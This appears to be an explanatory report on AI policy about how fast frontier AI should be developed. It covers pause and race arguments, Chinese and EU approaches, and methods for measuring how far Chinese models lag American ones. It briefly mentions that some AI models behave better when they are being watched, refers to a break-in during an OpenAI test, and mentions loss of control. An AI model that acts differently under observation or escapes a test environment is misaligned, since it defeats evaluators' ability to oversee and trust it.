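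In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how large the jump might be. The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. On those assumptions, companies that paused for two years at the start would have 16 times as much computing power afterwards. They would then make the same progress in about six and a half months, so the pause would delay reaching the second stage by only about a year.

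In Gan's model, the pause would still lower total risk as long as safety research continued at its normal rate. Two years of research would reduce the danger at every later level of capability by almost nine tenths. Gan presents his figures as a scenario, not as estimates. The model also can't be used to judge whether a sudden jump is worse than gradual progress, because it assumes that the danger of each advance depends on its size and on what researchers know by then, not on its speed.

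The overhang argument assumes that sudden jumps are worse than gradual progress. This is close to the first view's claim that rapid progress is dangerous, so anyone who uses the argument against a pause also has a reason to worry about rapid progress without one. The argument supports a steady pace over a stop followed by a rush, and it supports limiting the growth of computing power during any pause. It gives no reason to go faster than companies do now.

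### Staying ahead of a less careful rival

The argument about relative speed assumes that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever any one country decides. Only a country that is ahead can then use part of its lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner proposes. A leader can also shape the rules, because countries that depend on its models and chips may also adopt its standards.

Many supporters worry about what the winner would do with AI as well as about accidents. Aschenbrenner fears authoritarian control of the world if China reaches superintelligence first, according to the newsletter essay *AI acceleration*. The essay compares this to what Ord calls a "world in chains", in which a global regime uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. Someone who considers that outcome almost as bad as extinction will accept a lot of risk to prevent it.

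Whether a careful country can lower the overall risk by hurrying depends on how much riskier its rival's AI would be. Suppose the careful country's AI would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 15% chance. If each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first to finish matters, the overall risk is 10%. If the careful country hurries, its own risk rises to 8%, but its chance of finishing first rises to 90%, and the overall risk falls to 8.7%. If the rival's risk were only 6%, the overall risk would start at 5.5%, and the same haste would raise it to 7.8%.

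For faster development to lower risk, the country that speeds up must be much safer than its rival and stay that way while speeding up. The rival must also not speed up in response, because both countries would then take more risk without either improving its chance of finishing first.

A careful country can also protect its lead without developing AI faster, by restricting chip exports or guarding its models against theft. Amodei combines such measures with a slower pace at home, so he can accept most of the argument about relative speed while rejecting the one about absolute speed.

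### The Trump administration's case

The Trump administration puts more weight on staying ahead of China than on using a lead for safety. Its case for speed became more urgent in July 2026, when Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, became the first Chinese model to top Arena's widely watched coding ranking. NDTV reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that developments like this showed the United States could not risk slowing AI with excessive regulation. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that America's lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks".

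Sacks's conclusion follows if regulation slows development a lot and if American speed keeps China behind. Kimi K3 is weak evidence for either. One ranking for one kind of work is a poor measure of the overall lead, and the model's success does not show that American rules had held American companies back. Chow describes China's strategy as "fast following", so faster American progress may speed up China too. A smaller lead can also do less for safety, since a lead of a few weeks would allow only a few weeks of caution.

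On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. He expects audits could lower risk by encouraging more work on safety, but companies would gain as much from racing as before. The safety argument for a lead depends on someone deciding when to start using it for safety, and the accord leaves that decision to the companies.

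## The view that safeguards matter more than speed

Some people think the pace of development is the wrong thing to watch, because the harm a model does depends mostly on how well its developer tested it, where people use it and how well society can cope when it fails. Supporters of a slowdown and supporters of faster development, by contrast, agree that pace affects risk but disagree about whether going faster raises or lowers it.

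Suppose a fast country releases six frontier models a year, each with a 0.5% chance of causing a serious accident, and a slow country releases two, each with a 3% chance. The fast country then has about a 3% chance of a serious accident in a year and the slow one about 6%. The fast country stays safer only if haste doesn't push its accident rate above about 1% per model. Two American academics, the Chinese government and European legislators have each adopted some version of the view that safeguards matter more than speed, for different reasons.

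### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies even though both changed society enormously. They argue that a new technology affects the world in stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build it into products, people start using the products, and organisations eventually change how they work. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives the example of language models (the invention), AI code editors (the product) and untrained people writing simple apps (early use). He also warns of a big gap between models and useful products.

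Fast progress in the first stage does not necessarily speed up the later ones. Factory owners took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and their work. Hospitals and airlines are even slower to adopt new technology, because their mistakes can be serious and regulators oversee them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a country whose models improve twice as fast does not face twice the danger, because its hospitals will not adopt the models twice as fast.

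Narayanan and Kapoor also think most harm arises when people use AI, so the main defences belong there. A request for a persuasive email can look the same from a marketer as from a fraudster, but the recipient's email provider can check the sender and the links, and the bank can question the payment. In its outline, *AI as Normal Technology* calls resilience "the overarching approach to catastrophic risks". This means preparing society to limit damage and recover from it, for example by fixing vulnerable software or getting ready for pandemics. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restricting who may build powerful models because they think such restrictions are hard to enforce and would leave society dependent on a few companies, each of which could fail.

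Rapid progress in AI doesn't by itself refute this argument. Interest in the essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor called this strange in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), because their thesis had never depended on models falling short. By the same reasoning, the better models of 2026 aren't strong evidence against it either. The argument would be much weaker if people quickly handed high-stakes decisions to AI, or if serious harm occurred before ordinary use began.

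The harm in the Hugging Face incident came before ordinary use, because the break-in happened during a test. Cautious customers and regulators could not have slowed that test. They also have little influence over how AI companies use their own models for research, where Anthropic reported a steep rise in AI-led work. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the fault lay in a missing safeguard, since better isolation of the test would have prevented the break-in. But that safeguard had to be ready before OpenAI ran the test.

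A critic on the LessWrong forum makes a related objection in *AI is not normal technology* (2026), that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but this doesn't show that they will keep doing so. The critic still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because a country must not slow down its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. Resilience can therefore appeal to people who expect AI to be far from normal. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that the argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, so it isn't a general case against regulation.

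### China's doctrine of development and security

The Chinese government says it can pursue development and security together. In *理论视野下的安全与发展*, Peking University scholar Jie Dalei traces this formula's importance to October 2020, when the Communist Party's Central Committee made it part of the guiding ideology for the 2021–2025 five-year plan. Chen (2026) writes in *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* that the party kept it as a principle of the current plan, for 2026 to 2030.

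Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, applied the formula to AI in September 2026, writing that China must treat innovation as "the primary driving force, and security as the baseline requirement" (translated in Cowhig, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026). In July, President Xi Jinping had said in his keynote speech to the World AI Conference that China was improving its laws and ethical principles so that "this fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability" (Xi, 2026). He also called for measures to "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies describes this as his first known mention of that risk specifically for AI.

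Some people sum up Chinese policy more bluntly, as the claim that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. Xi's speech contains nothing so strong. The science minister, Yin Hejun, came close in an essay on AI when he endorsed the idea that "development is the greatest security", but he also called for better governance of AI. Zhang Ming, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, used almost the same words to warn against sacrificing growth to security, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Deputy Director of CASS Institute of Finance warns against excessive security concerns*, though he was talking about China's economy in general. The slogan gives more weight to speed than the official formula does, because it implies that a safeguard that slows development makes the country less secure.

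China's balance between growth and regulation has shifted repeatedly. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes a period of heavy investment and little regulation until early 2020, a crackdown on technology companies until late 2022, and then looser rules to revive growth and catch up. A fourth period began in early 2025 with the success of DeepSeek. If growth and regulation always supported each other, officials would have had less reason to keep switching between them.

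Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another contributor to DigiChina, thinks Chinese officials gave the safety of the underlying models low priority while those models lagged, and have given it more attention as the models approach the frontier. An October 2025 amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law promised, in a single article, to support AI research and improve monitoring of AI's risks. The amendment created no new binding duties, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #23*.

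The doctrine also covers much more than safety risk as defined here. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials often use it for the security of the Communist Party's rule. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that Chen sees the risks of AI mainly in terms of political control, technological independence and foreign threats. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the official concept of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". For example, a chatbot that refuses to discuss forbidden political topics might satisfy a censor but still help someone write malware.

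Some people in China dispute that speed and safety go together. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued for putting safety first in "Better slow than sorry", an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that the vice premier Ding Xuexiang warned in 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". MIRI is an American research institute that worries about humans losing control of AI.

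### Rules tied to risk in Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI according to risk and does not limit how fast it is developed. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and places heavier duties on companies as the risk increases. Most duties depend on how a system is used, because the same technique can filter spam or decide who gets a job interview. Nobody knows in advance what people will use a general-purpose model for, so the Act uses capability as the criterion for these models instead. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations.

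A company that takes three years to reach that threshold has the same duties as one that takes six months. Regulators therefore do not need to measure speed, and a slow but careless company cannot escape the rules. Companies can still develop harmless products quickly.

The Act's duties mostly apply to one model or product at a time, which is a weakness. If ten companies each release an acceptable model within a month, hospitals and power companies must adjust to all ten at once, and no single developer is responsible for the total strain. The threshold also becomes outdated as better methods let companies train equally capable models with fewer calculations. The European Commission can change it, but has to notice the problem in time.

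### A fast build-out outside AI

China's high-speed railways are a test of whether a country can build quickly and safely. By the official count, the network grew from under 700 kilometres at the end of 2008 to about 6,600 at the end of 2011. On 23 July 2011, during a thunderstorm near Wenzhou, one high-speed train ran into the back of another on a viaduct, killing 40 people and injuring 172.

The government's investigators published their report that December. Lightning had blown a fuse in the signalling equipment, which then kept showing the last state it had recorded before the fault, an empty track. The second train therefore got a green signal while the first was still on the line. Well-designed signalling shows red when it fails. The investigators blamed serious design flaws in the equipment, the railway ministry for letting it into service without proper vetting, and the local railway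 bureau for responding badly after the lightning strike. They held 54 people responsible.

The government had already cut train speeds in August, from 350 kilometres an hour to 300 on the fastest lines. It ordered safety inspections and suspended approval of new railway projects. In 2013 it abolished the railway ministry, which had both run and regulated the railways, and gave the two jobs to separate bodies. Trains on the Beijing–Shanghai line returned to 350 kilometres an hour in 2017.

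China's high-speed rail network passed 50,000 kilometres at the end of 2025. It had grown by about 3,100 kilometres a year since 2011, up from about 2,000 a year between 2008 and 2011. China has had no high-speed rail accident on the scale of Wenzhou since, though in 2022 a train hit a landslide in Guizhou province and derailed, killing the driver. Germany built its network far more slowly, yet a broken wheel caused the 1998 Eschede derailment, which killed 101 people.

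This record supports the claim that a country can make fast development much safer without permanently slowing it. But the remedy included a temporary slowdown, which gave engineers time to inspect the lines. Haste may also partly explain why the ministry vetted the signalling so poorly. People who think speed raises risk can therefore accept all these facts and argue that the safeguards came too late, after 40 people had died.

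The comparison with AI has limits. Railway engineers had understood collisions and fail-safe signals for more than a century, while AI researchers are still discovering how their systems can fail. Unlike railway signals, some AI models also behave better when they are being watched. Most importantly, China could learn from the accident by stopping the trains, finding the fault and repairing it. Nobody could do that after an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI, which a society might not survive.

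### Can safeguards keep up?

The main objection to this view is that safeguards take time to build, so whether they are ready depends on the pace of development. Even people who favour pursuing both goals report this problem. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) presented Chen's article under a subheading about technology outpacing existing laws. In Europe, the bodies writing technical standards for high-risk AI systems missed their 2025 deadline.

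The number of dangerous AI capabilities without a defence depends on both the pace of development and the time it takes to build safeguards. Suppose AI gains one new dangerous capability a year, and each takes nine months to defend against. On average, 0.75 dangerous capabilities have no defence at any given time. If the pace doubles, the average rises to 1.5. Cutting the time to build each defence from nine months to four and a half would bring it back to 0.75. Pace would have no effect on the average only if defences were ready before the capabilities arrived.

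People who put safeguards first can reply that many defences don't depend on knowing exactly what is coming. A hospital that keeps offline backups is better protected against an attack by a criminal, a hostile government or a runaway AI agent. Governments can pay for that work now, and it will be useful however fast AI develops. The reply is much weaker for alignment, where researchers may need to study a new model before they can make it safe.

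A stricter approach would make development wait for safeguards, as the thresholds in Amodei's November outline would. Unlike a fixed speed limit, this rule would let developers move faster as they got better at safety. It would also need a tester willing to hold back a model while a rival caught up. In 2011, for example, China's railway ministry had the power to keep faulty signals off the line, but it also had the competing duty of getting the lines built.

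## How a capability gap is turned into months

A country that holds back a model for extra testing needs to know how many months its lead will last. Tests of AI models measure the share of tasks each model solves. To convert those shares into a lag in months, an evaluator has to put the models on one scale and then work out when the leading country reached the follower's present level. The evaluator's choices in these steps can change the answer by several months.

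### From test results to a score

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded on 1 May that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI tested V4 and American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on nine benchmarks in five domains.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
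|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
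| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All five | Fitted score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

A plain average of the nine results would be 87% for GPT-5.5 and 72% for V4, but it would treat a point gained on an easy test as equal to a point gained on a hard one. CAISI instead used the simplest form of item response theory (IRT), in which a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

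p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

If ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. The more ability exceeds difficulty, the closer p gets to 100%. CAISI weighted the five domains equally when it fitted θ and δ to the results, and weighted the benchmarks equally within each domain.

CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4, so its odds are 3^(460/200), or about 12, times as high. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 and V4's are about 0.08, which is a 7% chance of success.

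| GPT-5.5's chance of solving a task | DeepSeek V4's chance |
|---|---|
| 99% | 89% |
| 90% | 42% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 1% |

The 460-point gap therefore makes little difference on easy tasks and a great deal on harder ones. It also looks smaller in whole-benchmark results, because a benchmark mixes the two. Suppose GPT-5.5 solves half the tasks in a test 99% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. It would score about 75%, and V4 would score about 48%. GPT-5.5's odds of success would be only about 3 times V4's when calculated from those averages, even though they are 12 times V4's on every task.

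CAISI gives each score a margin of error of plus or minus 28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap is 460 points, plus or minus about 40, and the odds are between 10 to 1 and 16 to 1.

### From a score to a date

To estimate how many months DeepSeek V4 lagged behind the best American models, CAISI fitted scores for 35 models and plotted the best American and Chinese ones by release date. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released on 7 August 2025. DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, eight and a half months later.

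DeepSeek's own results suggest a much shorter lag. On the tests it chose to report, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, so it could not have dropped tests on which V4 did well. It could still have chosen domains in which Chinese models tend to be weak.

Weighting the domains equally affects the size of the gap. Cyber security and abstract reasoning have one test each in the table, and V4 did badly on both. Together, those two tests get 40% of the weight, but they would get 22% if all nine tests counted equally. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the five science and mathematics tests. CAISI has good reason for its weights, since three similar mathematics competitions shouldn't count three times as much as cyber security, but someone who cared mainly about science would find a smaller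 gap.

V4's cyber result is also partly an estimate. CAISI had results for only some of the tasks and used the IRT model to fill in the rest, so part of the evidence depends on the assumptions it is supposed to support.

One of those assumptions is that a single number is enough to describe a model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, calls the one-parameter method the Rasch model. If two AI models take the same equally weighted tasks and solve the same number, the method gives them the same ability, even if one solved the cyber tasks and the other the mathematics. CAISI chose the Rasch model because it was simple and predicted results well, and promised a fuller account of its methods.

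CAISI gives error ranges for its scores but none for the eight months. Data from another index suggest that the range is wide.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. CAISI runs its own tests and fits individual tasks, whereas Epoch gathers whole-benchmark scores from its own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

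expected score = σ(α(C − D)).

*C* is the model's capability, or ECI score, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α, which CAISI's formula lacks, describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

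Few models have taken all the same tests, so Epoch uses the overlaps. Suppose an old model took tests X and Y, and a new model took Y and Z. Their results on Y show how far apart the two models are, and that difference helps show how much harder Z is than X. With enough overlaps, Epoch can compare models that share no tests. It leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

However, the gaps in the data aren't random. Stanford AIMS Lab calls them "missing-by-design", because the tests run on a model are related to its capability. If developers and evaluators try new models mainly on new tests, comparisons between old and new models depend on the few tests run on both, and an error in one of those can shift the scores of a whole generation of models.

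Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers are arbitrary, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a score means nothing on its own. Differences between scores can still be informative; when Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

Like CAISI's method, the index assumes that one number can capture a model's capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, states this assumption. A model that is excellent in one specialised field may get a low score. The index also includes almost no cyber security tests, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, whereas cyber security makes up a fifth of CAISI's weighting.

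Despite these differences, the two methods agree about V4. In Epoch's data of 1 September 2026 it scores 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150.

### Two ways to count the months

There are two common ways to turn a gap into a lag. The look-back method finds when the leader first reached the follower's current level and counts the months since. The division method divides the gap in points by the leader's rate of progress.

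On the ECI, the look-back method gives V4 a lag of eight and a half months, because GPT-5, the first American model to reach V4's score of 149.2, came out that much earlier. The division method gives a lag of almost 11 months. The best American model when V4 came out was GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7, and the gap of 12.5 points is divided by a rate of 14 points a year.

GPT-5.5 Pro came out one day before V4. Two days before V4's release, the best American score was 158.6, and the division method would have given a lag of eight months. GPT-5.5 Pro's release therefore added nearly three months to V4's lag under the division method but did not change it under the look-back method.

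The look-back method has a different weakness. Because national frontiers rise in jumps, a small error in the follower's score can move the starting date by months. Epoch's 90% interval for V4 runs from 147.5 to 151.2. American models first reached the bottom of that range in June 2025 and the top in November 2025. V4's lag could be anywhere from about five months to ten and a half, even if all the American scores are right.

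Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models show how much the choice of method can change the estimated lag. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the best model overall. At a rate of 14 points a year, that gap converts to a lag of about seven months, but Epoch reports an average lag of four months.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch decides that one model has caught up with another. It randomly resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates every score each time. If an open-weight model beats an earlier leader in at least 5% of those samples, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up, even if the leader is probably better. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

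On 28 May 2026, the last day of the period, the best open-weight model in the data Epoch used was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, with a score of 151.6. GPT-5.5 Pro led with 159.4. The division method gives a lag of 6.6 months. The strict look-back method gives 6.3 months, because the first model to score above 151.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025. If Kimi K2.6 beat both Gemini 3 Pro and the next leader, GPT-5.2 Pro, in 5% of the samples, the count would start with GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026, and the lag would be 3.7 months.

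Epoch's strict average is six months, while division gives seven. The remaining difference of about a month is small enough to come from rounding and uneven progress. Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis has the same mismatch, with an average gap of about 7 points but a lag of only three months.

Epoch's four months should therefore be read as the shortest plausible lag given the data. It doesn't contradict CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4, which compares a Chinese model with American ones and, unlike Epoch's, doesn't resolve uncertainty in the follower's favor.

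The division method also needs a current rate of progress, and the frontier may already be rising faster than 14 points a year. Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.6*, from a later edition of the index, lists a best score of 173. The trend line in Epoch AI's September data reaches only 169.9 by the end of 2026, though 173 is within its margin of error.

### Why a percentage gap misleads

Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the performance gap between the United States and China "has effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7%. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of 1,464.

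Arena's ratings are similar to the Elo ratings used in chess, where only the differences between ratings are meaningful. A model that is *d* points ahead should win a share of comparisons equal to 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is 56% for a 39-point lead. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, Opus 4.6 would still win 56% of the time, but its percentage lead in rating would fall to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 points instead would make that lead 8.4%.

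Even which rating is used as the divisor affects the result. Stanford HAI gives the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model as 3.3% in its summary and 3.4% in its main text. Both figures describe the same 49-point gap, apparently divided by the higher rating in the summary and by the lower rating in the main text.

Winning 56% of votes is a small lead, so the AI Index is right that Arena's voters found the two models close. But voters mostly see answers to the questions they happen to ask, and if both models answer an easy question well, the vote may depend on style. A model could win 56% of these votes and still be far ahead on long programming tasks. The 2.7% also can't be turned into months without finding out when an American model first reached 1,464.

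CAISI's scores have no natural zero either. V4's score of 800 is 63% of GPT-5.5's 1260, but that doesn't make it 63% as capable.

### Problems with the tests

Every method depends on the tests behind it, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to become saturated within one to three years. A test is saturated when the best models all score so high that it no longer separates them. A comparison that relies on saturated tests will make almost any follower seem to have caught up. With the difficulty and slope given for ARC-AGI in Epoch's example, a model with an ECI of 160 should score about 96% and a model with 170 about 99%. At 14 ECI points a year, that 10-point gap represents more than eight months of progress, yet it changes the test score by only about three percentage points, which a handful of faulty questions could hide. On PUMaC, one of CAISI's mathematics tests, all four models that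 CAISI compared scored within three points of one another.

Developers also choose which results to publish. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared developers' own scores with independent ones for 194 results and found that the developers' scores were 5 percentage points higher on average. Near the middle of the scale, that difference is worth about 1 ECI point, or less than a month of progress, on a test as steep as ARC-AGI, but about two months on one as shallow as WeirdML. SPAR found no significant difference in this bias between American and Chinese developers, so it should partly cancel out if an evaluator uses developers' scores for both countries, but not if the evaluator uses them for only one.

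Comparing only developers' own scores doesn't solve the problem if the follower selects the tests. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, its headline results seemed to put it level with American models that were a few weeks old. The blogger scaling01 argued in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a closer look at the benchmarks did not support this.

Private tests make it harder for developers to train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. V4 was 16 or 17 percentage points behind Opus 4.6 on CAISI's two non-public tests, PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, but slightly ahead on the public mathematics tests. Epoch also reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and suggests that their developers may work harder to raise public scores. But CAISI's two non-public tests measure different skills from the mathematics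 tests, so V4 may just be worse at those skills.

Outsiders cannot check private tests. CAISI built PortBench itself and had not yet published a detailed description of it when it reported V4's results. CAISI is also part of the government of one of the two countries it was comparing. ARC-AGI-2 is easier to trust in this respect because an independent foundation maintains it.

Results also depend on how the evaluator runs the model. CAISI gave every model the same agent software and the same limit on how much text it could process, up to a million weighted tokens (small pieces of text) for some tests. It acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of such settings. If CAISI had set a fixed budget in dollars instead of a limit on text, V4 could often have worked for longer. It was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the American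 model closest to it in price and ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

Epoch AI recalculates all index scores when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even when the model doesn't. Between Epoch's open-weight analysis and its September data, Kimi K2.6 fell from 151.6 to 151.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro rose from 159.4 to 161.7. The gap between them grew from about 8 points to 11, and the lag by the division method grew from under seven months to more than nine. The lag by the strict look-back method did not change, because Gemini 3 Pro was still the first model to beat Kimi K2.6. Revisions can also raise the follower's score, as when DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 144.6 in an earlier edition to 146.5 in the September data.

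Finally, all these lags measure the time between public releases. Suppose an American company keeps a model private for three months after finishing it, and a Chinese company releases a similar model one month after finishing it. If the releases are eight months apart, the Chinese company finished its model ten months after the American one.

### Rules for a fair comparison

1. Name the models, their release dates and the edition of the index. Take every score from the same edition.
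2. Choose the tests and their weights before running them, and publish how the result changes under other reasonable weights.
3. Run both countries' models with the same software and limits, and repeat the comparison with an equal budget in dollars.
4. Leave out tests on which both models score above about 90%. Include some private ones, and let an evaluator from a third country inspect them.
5. Give the gap in points with its error range. Never give it as a percentage of a rating.
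6. Calculate the lag by looking back, and repeat the calculation for the top and bottom of the follower's error range. If the division method gives a very different answer, find out why before publishing either.
7. Use the same definition of catching up for every country and every year.
8. State that the lag applies to public models, and add any evidence of how long each side holds its models back.

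## How far Chinese and European models are behind American ones

From 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese model was on average seven months behind the best American one, according to Epoch AI, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. Estimates for 2026 range from about one month to about ten, and some evaluators express the gap as a percentage instead. Much of the variation arises because evaluators test different skills and compare different models.

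Some studies cover only hacking skills. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had models attack simulated computer systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's Cyber ECI, a cyber security version of Epoch's index.

Other comparisons use general tests. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, compares scores on LiveBench, an online ranking of language models. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* and Mint report its figures. Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into an index from 0 to 100, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the index's November scores. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), co-written by Håvard Tveit Ihle, compares open-weight models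 with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

| Date | Evaluator | Scale | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI | Best Chinese and best American | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI | Best open-weight and best overall | 4 months on average |
| March 2026 | Stanford HAI | Arena votes | Best Chinese and best American | 2.7% |
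| April 2026 | CAISI | Nine benchmarks, IRT | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| Spring 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | Best open-weight and best closed | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Its own cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | ECI, own estimate | Kimi K3 and American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
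| July 2026 | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 and American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Early 2026 to October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in Mint and The Next Web | LiveBench | Best Chinese and best American | 15%, then 9% (May), 6% (June) and 3% (October) |
| August to November 2026 | Barry | Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 and closed models | 6 to 7 months |
| November 2026 | Artificial Analysis, in Ahmed | Artificial Analysis index, new method | Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 65 against 47 |

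Figures for open-weight models are a fair substitute for figures on Chinese models, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. When Tveit Ihle's analysis included only Chinese open models, the results back to July 2024 were basically the same. But these figures leave out Chinese models with private weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

### The Chinese releases of 2026

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model so far, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. But Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released a few days earlier, scored 151.0 on the ECI to V4's 149.2. The American frontier first passed 151.0 in November 2025, so K2.6 was about five months behind, compared with eight and a half for V4. A difference of less than 2 points changes the estimated lag by more than three months because the frontier score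 hardly rose between August and November. CAISI's estimate of eight months is therefore sound for V4 but may overstate China's lag.

On 13 June Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.2. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, the model came fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, and a comparable Western model had appeared about four months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 17% higher than GLM-5.2.

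Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and it entered the same index in third place, behind Fable 5, then 37 days old, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then seven days old. By Moonshot's count, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. scaling01 pointed out that the 35 included no tests of cyber security, biology or very long documents, and hardly any difficult mathematics. On FrontierMath, Epoch's set of hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) also found K3 well below the newest American models at cyber tasks.

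Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July, and Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 in August. By mid-September K3 was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. A model's rank depends on how many models are above it, regardless of how much better they are, so a month with many American releases can push a Chinese model down several places without changing the lag much.

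In the same month, Mozilla reported that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. DeepSeek also released V4.1 Flash, which ranked sixth in the world on LiveBench.

### Opposite headlines in October and November

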